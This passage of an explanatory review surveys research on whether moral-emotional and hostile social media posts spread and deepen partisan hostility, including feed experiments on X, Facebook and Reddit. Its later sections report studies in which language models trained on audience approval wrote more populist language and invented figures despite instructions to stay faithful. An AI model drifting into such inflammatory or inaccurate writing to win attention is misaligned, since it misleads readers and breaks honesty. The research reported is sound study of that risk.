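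This account fits the finding that moral-emotional tweets spread best within a camp, since condemnation earns approval only from people who agree with it. It is also consistent with praise spreading, because a threat from outside can make people thank and admire their own side as well as attack the other. When the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2015, positive emotional words were associated with the most sharing among people who supported the decision. During the 2016 election, conservative politicians' posts with words like "hero" and "faith" also spread widely.

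The effect also differs between speakers. In 2016, each moral-emotional word was associated with 27 per cent more retweets for Donald Trump but only 2 per cent more for Hillary Clinton, which wasn't a significant increase. The MAD model fits this result because it lets the effect depend on what each audience considers normal, but it would have fit the opposite result equally well.

The model also doesn't predict whether people would express more or less moral emotion on a site that made them less anonymous. Brady and colleagues cite evidence that people express more outrage when they aren't anonymous, presumably because their reputation benefits. But they also predict more moral emotion on impersonal sites, where people think of themselves mainly as members of a group, and making users less anonymous would also make a site more personal.

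A more precise claim is that people learn to express more outrage when others reward it with likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a program to recognize moral outrage, using 26,000 labelled tweets, and then checked whether people expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares.

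When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed only 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. Small effects can add up over time, as the researchers point out, but it would be a mistake to compound this one daily. That would require likes to double every day, from 5 to more than five billion in a month.

The effect was also weaker for people who had been tweeting for longer, which suggests that they had already learned what their followers liked. Likes and shares made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common and people may copy those around them. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter supported the idea that rewards cause some of the outrage, so outrageous news on consecutive days probably doesn't fully explain the relationship.

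If this is right, moral contagion affects what people write as well as what they share, though the daily effect in these data is small.

### Other sites and other countries

Most of this evidence comes from American users of Twitter and Facebook, but something similar happens on YouTube in South Korea. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, collected 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. They trained a model to classify the moral emotions in each video's title and thumbnail, including condemnation, praise and sympathy for people who suffer.

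In both countries, videos that condemned somebody's morals got more views, likes and comments, with the largest effect on comments. Of the emotions studied, only condemnation was associated with more likes and comments. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on English, retweets or one particular word list. The American results are probably noisier, because the people who labelled the training examples agreed less about the English videos (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about the Korean ones (0.75). Like most of the other studies, this one can't rule out that channels use condemning titles for their biggest stories.

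The subjects that attract attention can differ between sites even within one country. In *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, Yuan and Chang (2026) compared about 2 million TikTok posts with 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 American presidential campaign. On both sites, people posted more about the economy than about abortion or immigration. On TikTok, posts about immigration and posts with pro-life hashtags had the biggest peaks in views per post. On Instagram, posts about the economy got the most views, and posts with pro-life hashtags got the fewest.

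Yuan and Chang attribute the difference to the sites' design. TikTok recommends new posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so a post on a less common subject can suddenly reach a huge audience, while Instagram relies more on established accounts. This is plausible, but the two sites also have different users, and the study can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't test whether moral words help a post get views, because it compares view counts across subjects, not across posts on the same subject with more or fewer moral words.

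Yuan and Chang found a lot of moral language in the captions of posts about the economy, especially about cryptocurrency, which people discussed in terms of loyalty and government overreach. It would therefore also be wrong to treat the economy as the unemotional subject in this comparison. Local issues such as the price of parking could presumably become just as moralized.

On Chinese social media, the effect of moral-emotional words on sharing depends on whom or what people blame. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* compares posts about several kinds of scandal. When people blamed individuals, such as officials who deal directly with the public, moral-emotional wording spread widely. When they blamed a system, as in disputes about how the authorities run education, the effect was weaker and sometimes reversed. In debates about gender-based violence,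 expressions of fear spread, while moral-emotional wording could reduce sharing.

Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than official and verified accounts did, so Rathje and colleagues' figures for politicians may not apply to everybody else, or vice versa. A general rule such as "add moral outrage" is also of limited use to a writer, because the same wording may help a post about a rude official and hurt one about school admissions.

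### Sharing within one camp

Even a reliable way to get shares wouldn't necessarily divide people. Suppose anglers share one notice 40 times and swimmers never share it, while each group shares another notice 20 times. The first might be a demand that swimmers stay out of the lake, and the second a warning about broken glass on the beach. Both notices have 40 shares, so a search for high share counts would find both.

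Rathje and colleagues couldn't see who was sharing the posts they studied. Angry reactions to a liberal outlet's post about Trump might have come from liberals angry at Trump or from conservatives angry at the outlet. Liberals seem the more likely source, since people mostly follow outlets they agree with. The 2017 Twitter finding suggests the same, because moral-emotional words helped tweets spread more within each camp than between them. Much of the engagement measured in these studies may be people on one side agreeing with each other.

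A post seen only by people who agree with it is a poor candidate for a scissor statement, because no one who sees it will dispute it.

A message can still divide two groups when it reaches only one of them. If a notice that spreads only among anglers persuades them to allow one hour of swimming a day instead of two, the gap between them and the swimmers grows from four hours to five. But if the anglers who share the notice already agreed with it completely, the gap stays at four, even if they share it just as often.

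Sharing a message can also change how the other side sees the person who shares it. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments, partisans who shared moral-emotional messages seemed more committed to their own side, but members of the other party saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. For example, a swimmer who isn't bothered by a notice calling swimmers selfish might still stop greeting the neighbour who shared it.

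## Whether seeing divisive posts makes people more hostile

The fourth premise is that seeing divisive messages changes people. The MetaFilter commenter runcibleshaw doubted a similar claim, arguing that controversial headlines only set off existing disagreements. Several teams have tested the premise by changing the feeds of real social media users. Some found that users' feelings changed a little, and others found no change.

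### What an engagement-ranked feed picks out

An engagement-ranked feed first shows the posts that a program predicts the user will like, share, reply to or linger over. A chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts the user follows. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users. Each user then read the tweets from both of their feeds in random order and answered questions about each one.

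The ranked feed had more tweets whose authors were hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations of the chronological feed. Its political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations). After reading its tweets, people felt worse about their political out-group (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, all four emotions in the survey, when reading the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because a company presumably keeps an algorithm that brings people back.

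People's choice of accounts to follow can't easily explain these differences, since the chronological feed already reflects it. To test whether the algorithm was giving people angry tweets because they enjoyed them, the researchers asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Readers valued the ranked feed's tweets slightly more overall, but valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed.

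An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. The resulting selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one produced by Twitter's ranking.

However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. In the village, an angler with this kind of feed would stop seeing swimmers insult anglers but would still see anglers insult swimmers. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new selection didn't significantly change how readers felt about either party.

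When two tweets had the same rating, a modified version ranked the one without hostility to the out-group higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, while a company could draw on far more, including civil posts from the other side.

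The audit is good evidence of what Twitter's algorithm selected in early 2023, but weaker evidence of lasting harm. People reported how they felt right after reading each tweet, and the survey made them consider tweets they might otherwise have scrolled past. Someone who feels a little worse about Republicans after each of ten tweets may, by the next morning, feel the same about them as before reading any.

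### Turning hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how many hostile posts people saw and measured their feelings afterwards. *Science* published a later version in 2025. The researchers worked without help from X, as Twitter is now called. Their browser extension intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before the user saw it:

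1. A small language model picked out the political posts.
2. GPT-3.5 checked the text of each one for eight attitudes. These included dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and bias against facts that favour the other side.
3. The extension counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.
4. Depending on the user's group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, added extra ones, or left the feed alone.

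A village notice reading "Swimmers lie about the water level, and no angler should share a bench or a committee with one" might express four of these attitudes and so count as hostile under this rule, even though it contains no swearing.

The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed the same for three days, and then the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. The researchers ran two experiments, one that reduced exposure to hostile posts and one that increased it, each with its own control group. The table shows the differences from the control groups, with warmth and emotions on scales from 0 to 100.

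| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Calmness and excitement didn't change significantly. The final survey, taken the day after the experiment, asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, and no emotion changed significantly there either. The change in feelings about the other party therefore seems to have outlasted the anger, at least until that day. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

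Each result is fairly uncertain by itself. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and barely excludes zero. But the two experiments used different people, and their results were in opposite directions, as expected. If hostile posts made no difference, the chance of both results being this large and in those directions would be about 1 in 3,000.

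Participants also seem unlikely to have just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74 per cent reported that the extension hadn't affected their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team hadn't removed anything, so anyone who scrolled far enough could still see hostile posts.

This is the most direct test so far of whether a model can identify posts that change people's feelings. The Reddit controversy predictions were compared with votes, and GPT-4o's output was compared with research assistants' judgments of television news. Here, a model scored each post from its text before the participant saw it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see more or fewer high-scoring posts, then measured how they felt about the other party. The model was GPT-3.5, which is very weak by the standards of late 2026.

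Still, the model only applied a checklist and wasn't asked to predict which posts would divide people. The experiment doesn't show whether a post with seven of the eight attitudes does more damage than a post with four. It also changed how much politics people saw, because moving hostile political posts down the feed makes room for other posts, many of them not political, and adding hostile posts adds politics. Some of the effect might therefore come from the amount of politics rather than the hostility. To separate the two, researchers could replace each hostile post with a mild political one.

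The extra hostile posts came from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, so X was already recommending such posts to people on the reader's side. This suggests that a message can make people more hostile without reaching the group it attacks.

Piccardi and colleagues describe their effects as equal to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The yearly rise is small, so a person who rated the other party at 20 degrees would now rate it at about 22 or 18, depending on the direction of the effect.

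The effect of a single post is smaller still. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. A 23 per cent increase adds about four hostile posts a day, or 27 over the week. Dividing 2.48 degrees by 27 gives less than a tenth of a degree per post. This is a crude average, and a few posts may have caused most of the change, but a scissor statement that could ruin a friendship in an afternoon would need a far larger effect than the posts people normally see on X.

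Hostile posts didn't get more engagement than milder political posts in the participants' feeds, although political posts overall got more than other posts. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Rathje and colleagues found about out-group words, since they counted friendly mentions of opponents as well as hostile ones. Showing people fewer hostile posts didn't significantly change how often they liked or shared posts, or how much time they spent on X.

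### The 2020 election experiments

Earlier, larger experiments had suggested otherwise. Before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of academics change the feeds of consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook showed half of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what this half saw. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

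The researchers then compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, extreme opinions and belief in false claims. None changed significantly. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure. They also calculated that the sample was large enough to detect a change of just 0.019 in affective polarization, so having too few participants is unlikely to explain the result.

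Users with the altered feed also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, so changing the feed didn't change their preferences.

In another experiment from the same project, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on the sites. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers had predicted that chronological feeds would reduce polarization over issues, but they found no detectable effect on issue polarization or affective polarization. Removing reshared posts or political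 advertisements made no measurable difference to polarization either.

Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the election period, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. The standard feed shown to the control group may therefore have been less harmful than usual, which would make it harder to detect any harm by comparing it with a chronological feed.

### Later experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit

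All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had already used the sites, often for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological one.

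Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions about policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Neither change significantly affected affective polarization or which party people supported.

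Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched it off still followed the accounts they had already found, so they kept seeing posts from many of them. If that is right, the Meta experiments couldn't show how Meta's algorithms had affected users years earlier. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may just react differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality.

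The algorithm in the X experiment may have increased ideological polarization, even though it had no effect on affective polarization. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the researchers warn that their sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found that tweets from the ranked feed made people feel worse about the other side as they read them. In the seven-week experiment, run on the same site a few months later, the ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization. X changed between the two studies and their samples differed, but the comparison suggests that many of these momentary reactions fade or are diluted by everything else people see.

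Changes designed to make feeds friendlier have had small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms for six months around the 2024 election on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. One algorithm promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added reliable news, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to interest both parties.

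Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. The researchers found no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy with the other side.

Two algorithms had significant effects by themselves: the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The news result shows that a feed can reduce polarization without hiding hostile posts. This is a little puzzling because, in the Gauthier experiment, X's own algorithm showed people 58 per cent fewer posts from news organizations without making them measurably more polarized. Perhaps the selection of outlets matters, since Stray and colleagues chose 95 credible ones with a range of political views.

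With the friendlier feeds, people spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. They also reported somewhat worse experiences, especially with the algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes, so people may not enjoy a feed that improves relations between the parties.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of the change | Effect on feelings about the parties |
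|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer or 23% more hostile posts | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five friendlier rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

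Much of the disagreement is probably due to how much each study reduced people's exposure to hostile posts. Nyhan and colleagues changed which sources people saw posts from without filtering for tone, and uvincivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw, or about one fewer per day. Piccardi and colleagues removed roughly 15 hostile posts per day from the average participant's feed. The studies define hostility differently, but the difference is too small to make the two reductions comparable.

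Facebook feeds also contained less political content for an experiment to change. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of a typical user's feed in 2020, compared with an average of 32 per cent for participants in the Piccardi experiment. Those participants saw more politics than X users in general, because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political, about a quarter of the people they screened. The effect on all X users would probably be smaller. Deactivating Facebook altogether is a much larger change, and it did reduce political polarization in a 2018 experiment.

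A feed change that lasted six months did not have a much larger effect than one that lasted a week, which suggests that hostility doesn't build up steadily with exposure, although the two changes also differed in other ways. Feelings may instead settle at a new level within days and stay there while the feed stays the same. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people only a day after the experiment, so we can't tell from their study whether feelings return to the old level once the feed does.

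Results also depend on what researchers measure and when. People asked about a tweet they have just read will report reactions that a survey weeks later misses. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. An experimenter who measured only affective polarization would have missed the main effect of X's algorithm.

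Election timing is a weaker explanation. Nyhan and colleagues note that minds may be especially hard to change during a bitter campaign, when people hear about politics everywhere. But Piccardi and colleagues found effects in the summer of an election year, and Stray and colleagues found effects during and after the campaign. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in 2023, when there was no presidential election.

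Adding a hostile post to a feed may also have a larger effect than removing one. Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar possibility about like-minded posts, which they reduced but, for ethical reasons, did not increase. In the Piccardi experiments, showing people about four more hostile posts per day had roughly as large an effect as showing them about 15 fewer. The added posts may have had more effect because they came from the hundred highest-scoring ones available, but the difference could also be chance, since the confidence intervals are wide. If the difference is real, experiments that make feeds calmer understate the effect a deliberately divisive feed could have.

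Each of these experiments also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of a site's users, while everyone else posted as before. Changing the ranking for everyone would also change which posts got likes, and so what people wrote. Stray and colleagues expect a friendlier algorithm to have a larger effect if a whole site adopted it. The same reasoning suggests that a divisive algorithm would too, but no experiment on individual users can measure this.

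On balance, hostile posts seem to make people slightly more hostile, by only a couple of degrees on a 100-degree scale. If runcibleshaw claimed that such posts only reveal hostility that already exists, that was wrong.

### Division without a ranking algorithm

Some division might appear on social media no matter how a site ranks its posts. To study this, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated social network. Its 500 users were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with profiles based on people in an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a simulated user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

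The users soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (ties between groups − ties within groups) ÷ all ties

On a scale from −1, where people follow only members of their own group, to 1, where they follow only members of other groups, the average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92 per cent of ties were within a group. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of the posts getting 90 per cent of the reposts.

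More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. The correlation was close to zero in one of the five runs. The simulation is therefore much stronger evidence that people sort themselves into camps than that extremists win the most attention.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic network used a simple one to fill half of each user's ten-post timeline with posts from accounts the user didn't follow, favouring posts that already had many reposts. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from a version that showed those outside posts in chronological order. Attention became much more equal, but users were just as segregated by party, and the link between partisanship and attention became stronger.

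None of the other five changes they tried solved the problem. Showing users more posts from the other party had very little effect. Promoting posts that scored well for reasoning and empathy worked best, but it moved the index only to −0.74, meaning about 87 per cent of ties were still within a group. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

These users were language models playing partisans, and such models often exaggerate the differences between groups, so they may have followed their own party more faithfully than people would. Two other language models produced the same general pattern, but they could share this bias. More importantly, Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed whom, not whether anyone came to dislike the other side, and people can follow only their own side without being hostile to the other.

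In a later simulation, reported in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users engaged more with verified news when their feed contained more of it. A comparable study of real people found a change in the same direction. But the comparison only covered engagement with news, and a simulation could predict that correctly and still be wrong about who comes to dislike whom.

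## Language models rewarded for attention

The ranking algorithms in most of those experiments could only choose among existing posts. A language model can write new ones, and a company can train it to write posts that get the most attention. If the fifth premise is right, this training will lead the model to write divisive messages even though nobody asked for them. (The premise also covers training a model to persuade people, which uses a different reward.) Some models favour "us" over "them" before anyone rewards them for attention, so researchers need to know how models write without the reward before they can attribute divisive messages to it.

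### How models write without the reward

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Each model wrote 2,000 sentences, and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Some of the models were base models, trained only to predict text. Others were trained further to follow instructions or to give answers people prefer.

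Of the 56 models that received only the opening words, 52 were significantly more positive about "we" than about "they", and 50 were significantly more negative about "they". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher for "they". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 per cent of "they" sentences were positive, odds 93 per cent higher would make about 45 per cent of "we" sentences positive.

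The models probably learned this pattern from human writing. In samples of the web text that developers use for training, "we" sentences had 68 per cent higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, and "they" sentences had 70 per cent higher odds of being negative than "we" sentences.

Training on partisan text made the bias much stronger. Hu and colleagues trained several older models further on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans. The odds of a negative sentence were 83 per cent higher for "they" than for "we" before this training, and 550 per cent higher after it. But when the researchers first removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the tweets, a small model ended up about as biased as before the training, or less biased.

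Models with further training on people's preferences tended to be less biased than base models, and most chatbots have had such training. The test is also crude, because "they" doesn't always refer to a rival group, and a sentence like "We are sorry for the delay" can count as negative without insulting anyone. A difference in tone between the two kinds of sentence doesn't show that two groups of readers would react differently to them.

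In simulated political discussions, GPT-4 mostly agreed with people. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, took 2016 threads from two Reddit communities, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. They replaced a comment in each thread with one written by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given no information about the original author, only 1.8 per cent of its comments in the Trump community and 0.6 per cent in the Clinton community opposed the community's candidate.

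When GPT-4 could read the author's earlier comments, it almost stopped opposing the candidate, even though 22.3 per cent of the histories in the Trump community and 11.0 per cent in the Clinton community were critical. Even when Cirulli and colleagues gave GPT-4 an invented history of strong opposition, fewer than 30 per cent of its comments opposed the candidate. In every version, at most about 1 per cent of comments contained violent language.

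The real comments GPT-4 replaced were mostly neutral too, so some of its mildness was realistic. GPT-4 also classified the comments and may have missed subtle opposition. Still, its comments were far from what we would expect of a model that starts fights on its own. Chatbots have learned from plenty of hostile text, but they may need to be pushed before they write that way.

### Training on an audience's choices

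In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested one such push on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real US congressional candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

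For each product, candidate or article, the training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two competing messages.
2. Twenty simulated respondents read both and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like.
3. The researchers kept the message that most of the audience preferred.
4. The model trained on these winners, which made it more likely to write similar messages.

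In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience members said about the two messages. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their original versions on new material. The trained models won between 50 and 57.5 per cent of the contests, with the largest gain for Qwen's social media posts. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content, and the table gives the percentage it flagged. Where there are two numbers, the first is for training on the winners alone and the second is for training that also used the audience's comments.

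| Type of message | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.7 | 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5, 25.0 |
| Campaign statements with invented figures | 5.7 | 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4, 6.4 |
| Social media posts with invented figures | 1.7 | 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6, 5.5 |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe or illegal acts | 1.6 | 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 |
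| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9 | 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 |

El and Zou describe one of these changes, Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, as 188.6 per cent more disinformation. That is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. But Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training.

"Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. This is a serious fault in a news post, but it's hard to see how it would set two groups against each other.

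Populist language is more directly related to social division. The study used GPT-4o to detect stock phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one case, the original model's output described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while output from the trained versions accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting it. Training had added a reference to a political out-group, a kind of phrase associated with more sharing in real posts by American politicians.

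A slight preference in the audience is enough to produce a change of this size. Suppose a fifth of a model's notices for the village website are snide. If it writes notices in pairs, both will be snide 4 per cent of the time, and exactly one will be snide 32 per cent of the time. If the villagers choose the snide notice in six out of ten mixed pairs, then:

share of winning notices that are snide = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.32 ≈ 0.23

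If a model learns to write like the winning notices, the share of its notices that are snide will rise from 20 per cent to 23 per cent. Nine more rounds would raise it to about 64 per cent, provided the villagers don't tire of snide notices. El and Zou ran only one round, so their results may understate the effect of a company training a model on audience reactions month after month.

However, they compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. Further training might make a model follow its instructions less closely, whatever messages it is trained on. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

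When El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populist language still rose, by 19 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the original audience. They suggest that populist language appeals to many kinds of people. Invented figures did not increase on average in campaign statements, and in social media posts they fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

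They tested only the sales task with real people, so the study does not show whether real voters like the populist statements. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the trained Llama, and chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9 per cent of the time. The close match is encouraging for the method, but the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs.

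El and Zou also didn't measure division. They didn't sort the audience into opposed groups or ask how anyone felt about the other side after reading a message. The reward may even have worked against division, because a message had to win over most of a mixed audience. Populist language can do that by attacking someone outside the audience. For example, a village notice that blames the water company for the state of the lake may appeal to both anglers and swimmers and bring them closer together.

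So the experiment supports a limited version of the premise: training for approval can make a model's political writing somewhat more inflammatory, even when it is told to stick to the facts. Some companies already restrict such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the election job but accepted the sales and social media ones.

### Learning from likes

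In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) used likes from real people instead of choices by simulated ones. They collected 226,775 Brazilian videos related to climate change and about 2.8 million comments. Videos got more likes per view when they made moral or emotional appeals and fewer when they relied on logic or authority. Emotional comments were more likely to get likes, and informative comments got more replies, so a model trained for likes might learn to write differently from one trained for replies.

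The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on the most-liked tenth of a set of emotional comments, and another copy on randomly chosen ones. El and Zou's experiment lacked this kind of control. Comments from the model trained on popular comments were predicted to get 7.25 likes on average, compared with 2.20 for those from the other model.

Nobody posted the generated comments, so they had no real likes to count. Dong and colleagues predicted each comment's likes by finding the real comment most similar in meaning and using its like count. A model that imitates popular comments will do well on this test. But real likes also depend on who sees a comment and when, and a hundred near-copies of a popular joke would probably not all be popular.

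The scores do not show that likes favour the more divisive position. Comments by a model trained on statements of belief in climate change scored 3.23, compared with 2.37 for a model trained on extreme denial and 1.91 for one trained on ordinary denial. This may just reflect the audience, since most people who watch climate videos probably accept climate change. The same training on a forum for sceptics could easily have reversed the order.

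Dong and colleagues also tested whether programs could predict which of two comments had more likes. The best program, a Portuguese-language model, was right 88 per cent of the time on random pairs but only 49 per cent of the time on pairs of similar length, no better than guessing. It had apparently relied on length. GPT-4.1 was right on 69 per cent of the similar-length pairs, so the wording does carry some information about likes. But a model trained to write comments that the Portuguese-language model rated highly might have learned little more than to write comments of the right length.

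### Choosing posts for a feed

A language model can also influence what gets attention by ranking other people's posts. Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok, his company's model, would take over ranking on X, and Bluesky has launched a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to build feeds from users' descriptions. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), Pagan, Barrie and colleagues tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in this role. They repeatedly gave each model 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and had it choose the top ten. The models saw only each post's text, not its author or number of likes.

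The researchers used six different instructions, and another program scored every post for polarization from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher the chosen posts scored than the available posts, averaged over models and sites.

| What the model had to choose | Difference in polarization score |
|---|---|
| Posts likely to generate debate | +0.23 |
| No stated aim ("Rank these posts") | +0.21 |
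| Posts likely to get likes, shares and comments | +0.16 |
| Informative posts | +0.15 |
| Popular posts, or posts of general interest | about +0.02 |

It's hard to attribute the models' apparent preference for divisive posts to the pursuit of attention, because asking for engagement produced a smaller preference than giving no aim, and one not much larger than asking for informative posts.

The polarization score may also mostly be detecting news. Pagan and colleagues used the same kind of tweet-reading model to produce the score and to sort posts by topic, and the average score closely followed the share of posts about news and social concerns. On X, the average score was 0.45 and the share was 45 per cent. On Bluesky the figures were 0.80 and 78 per cent, and on Reddit 0.82 and 82 per cent. The models chose many more news posts than diary-like ones when they had no stated aim, but that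 doesn't necessarily mean they prefer divisive posts.

When the aim was engagement, Claude and Gemini chose more abusive posts, with toxicity scores 0.14 and 0.12 above average on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o Mini's choices were only 0.03 above. When the aim was information, all three chose posts less toxic than average. The models were not trained on engagement data for the task. They seem to have learned from ordinary text that rude posts get reactions, and to have used this when asked for engagement.

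The models also chose quite different posts for popularity and engagement, goals that a company might treat as the same. The posts they chose as "popular" were more positive in tone than average, whereas those they chose for likes, shares and comments were the most negative of all.

### AI-written posts on LinkedIn and Reddit

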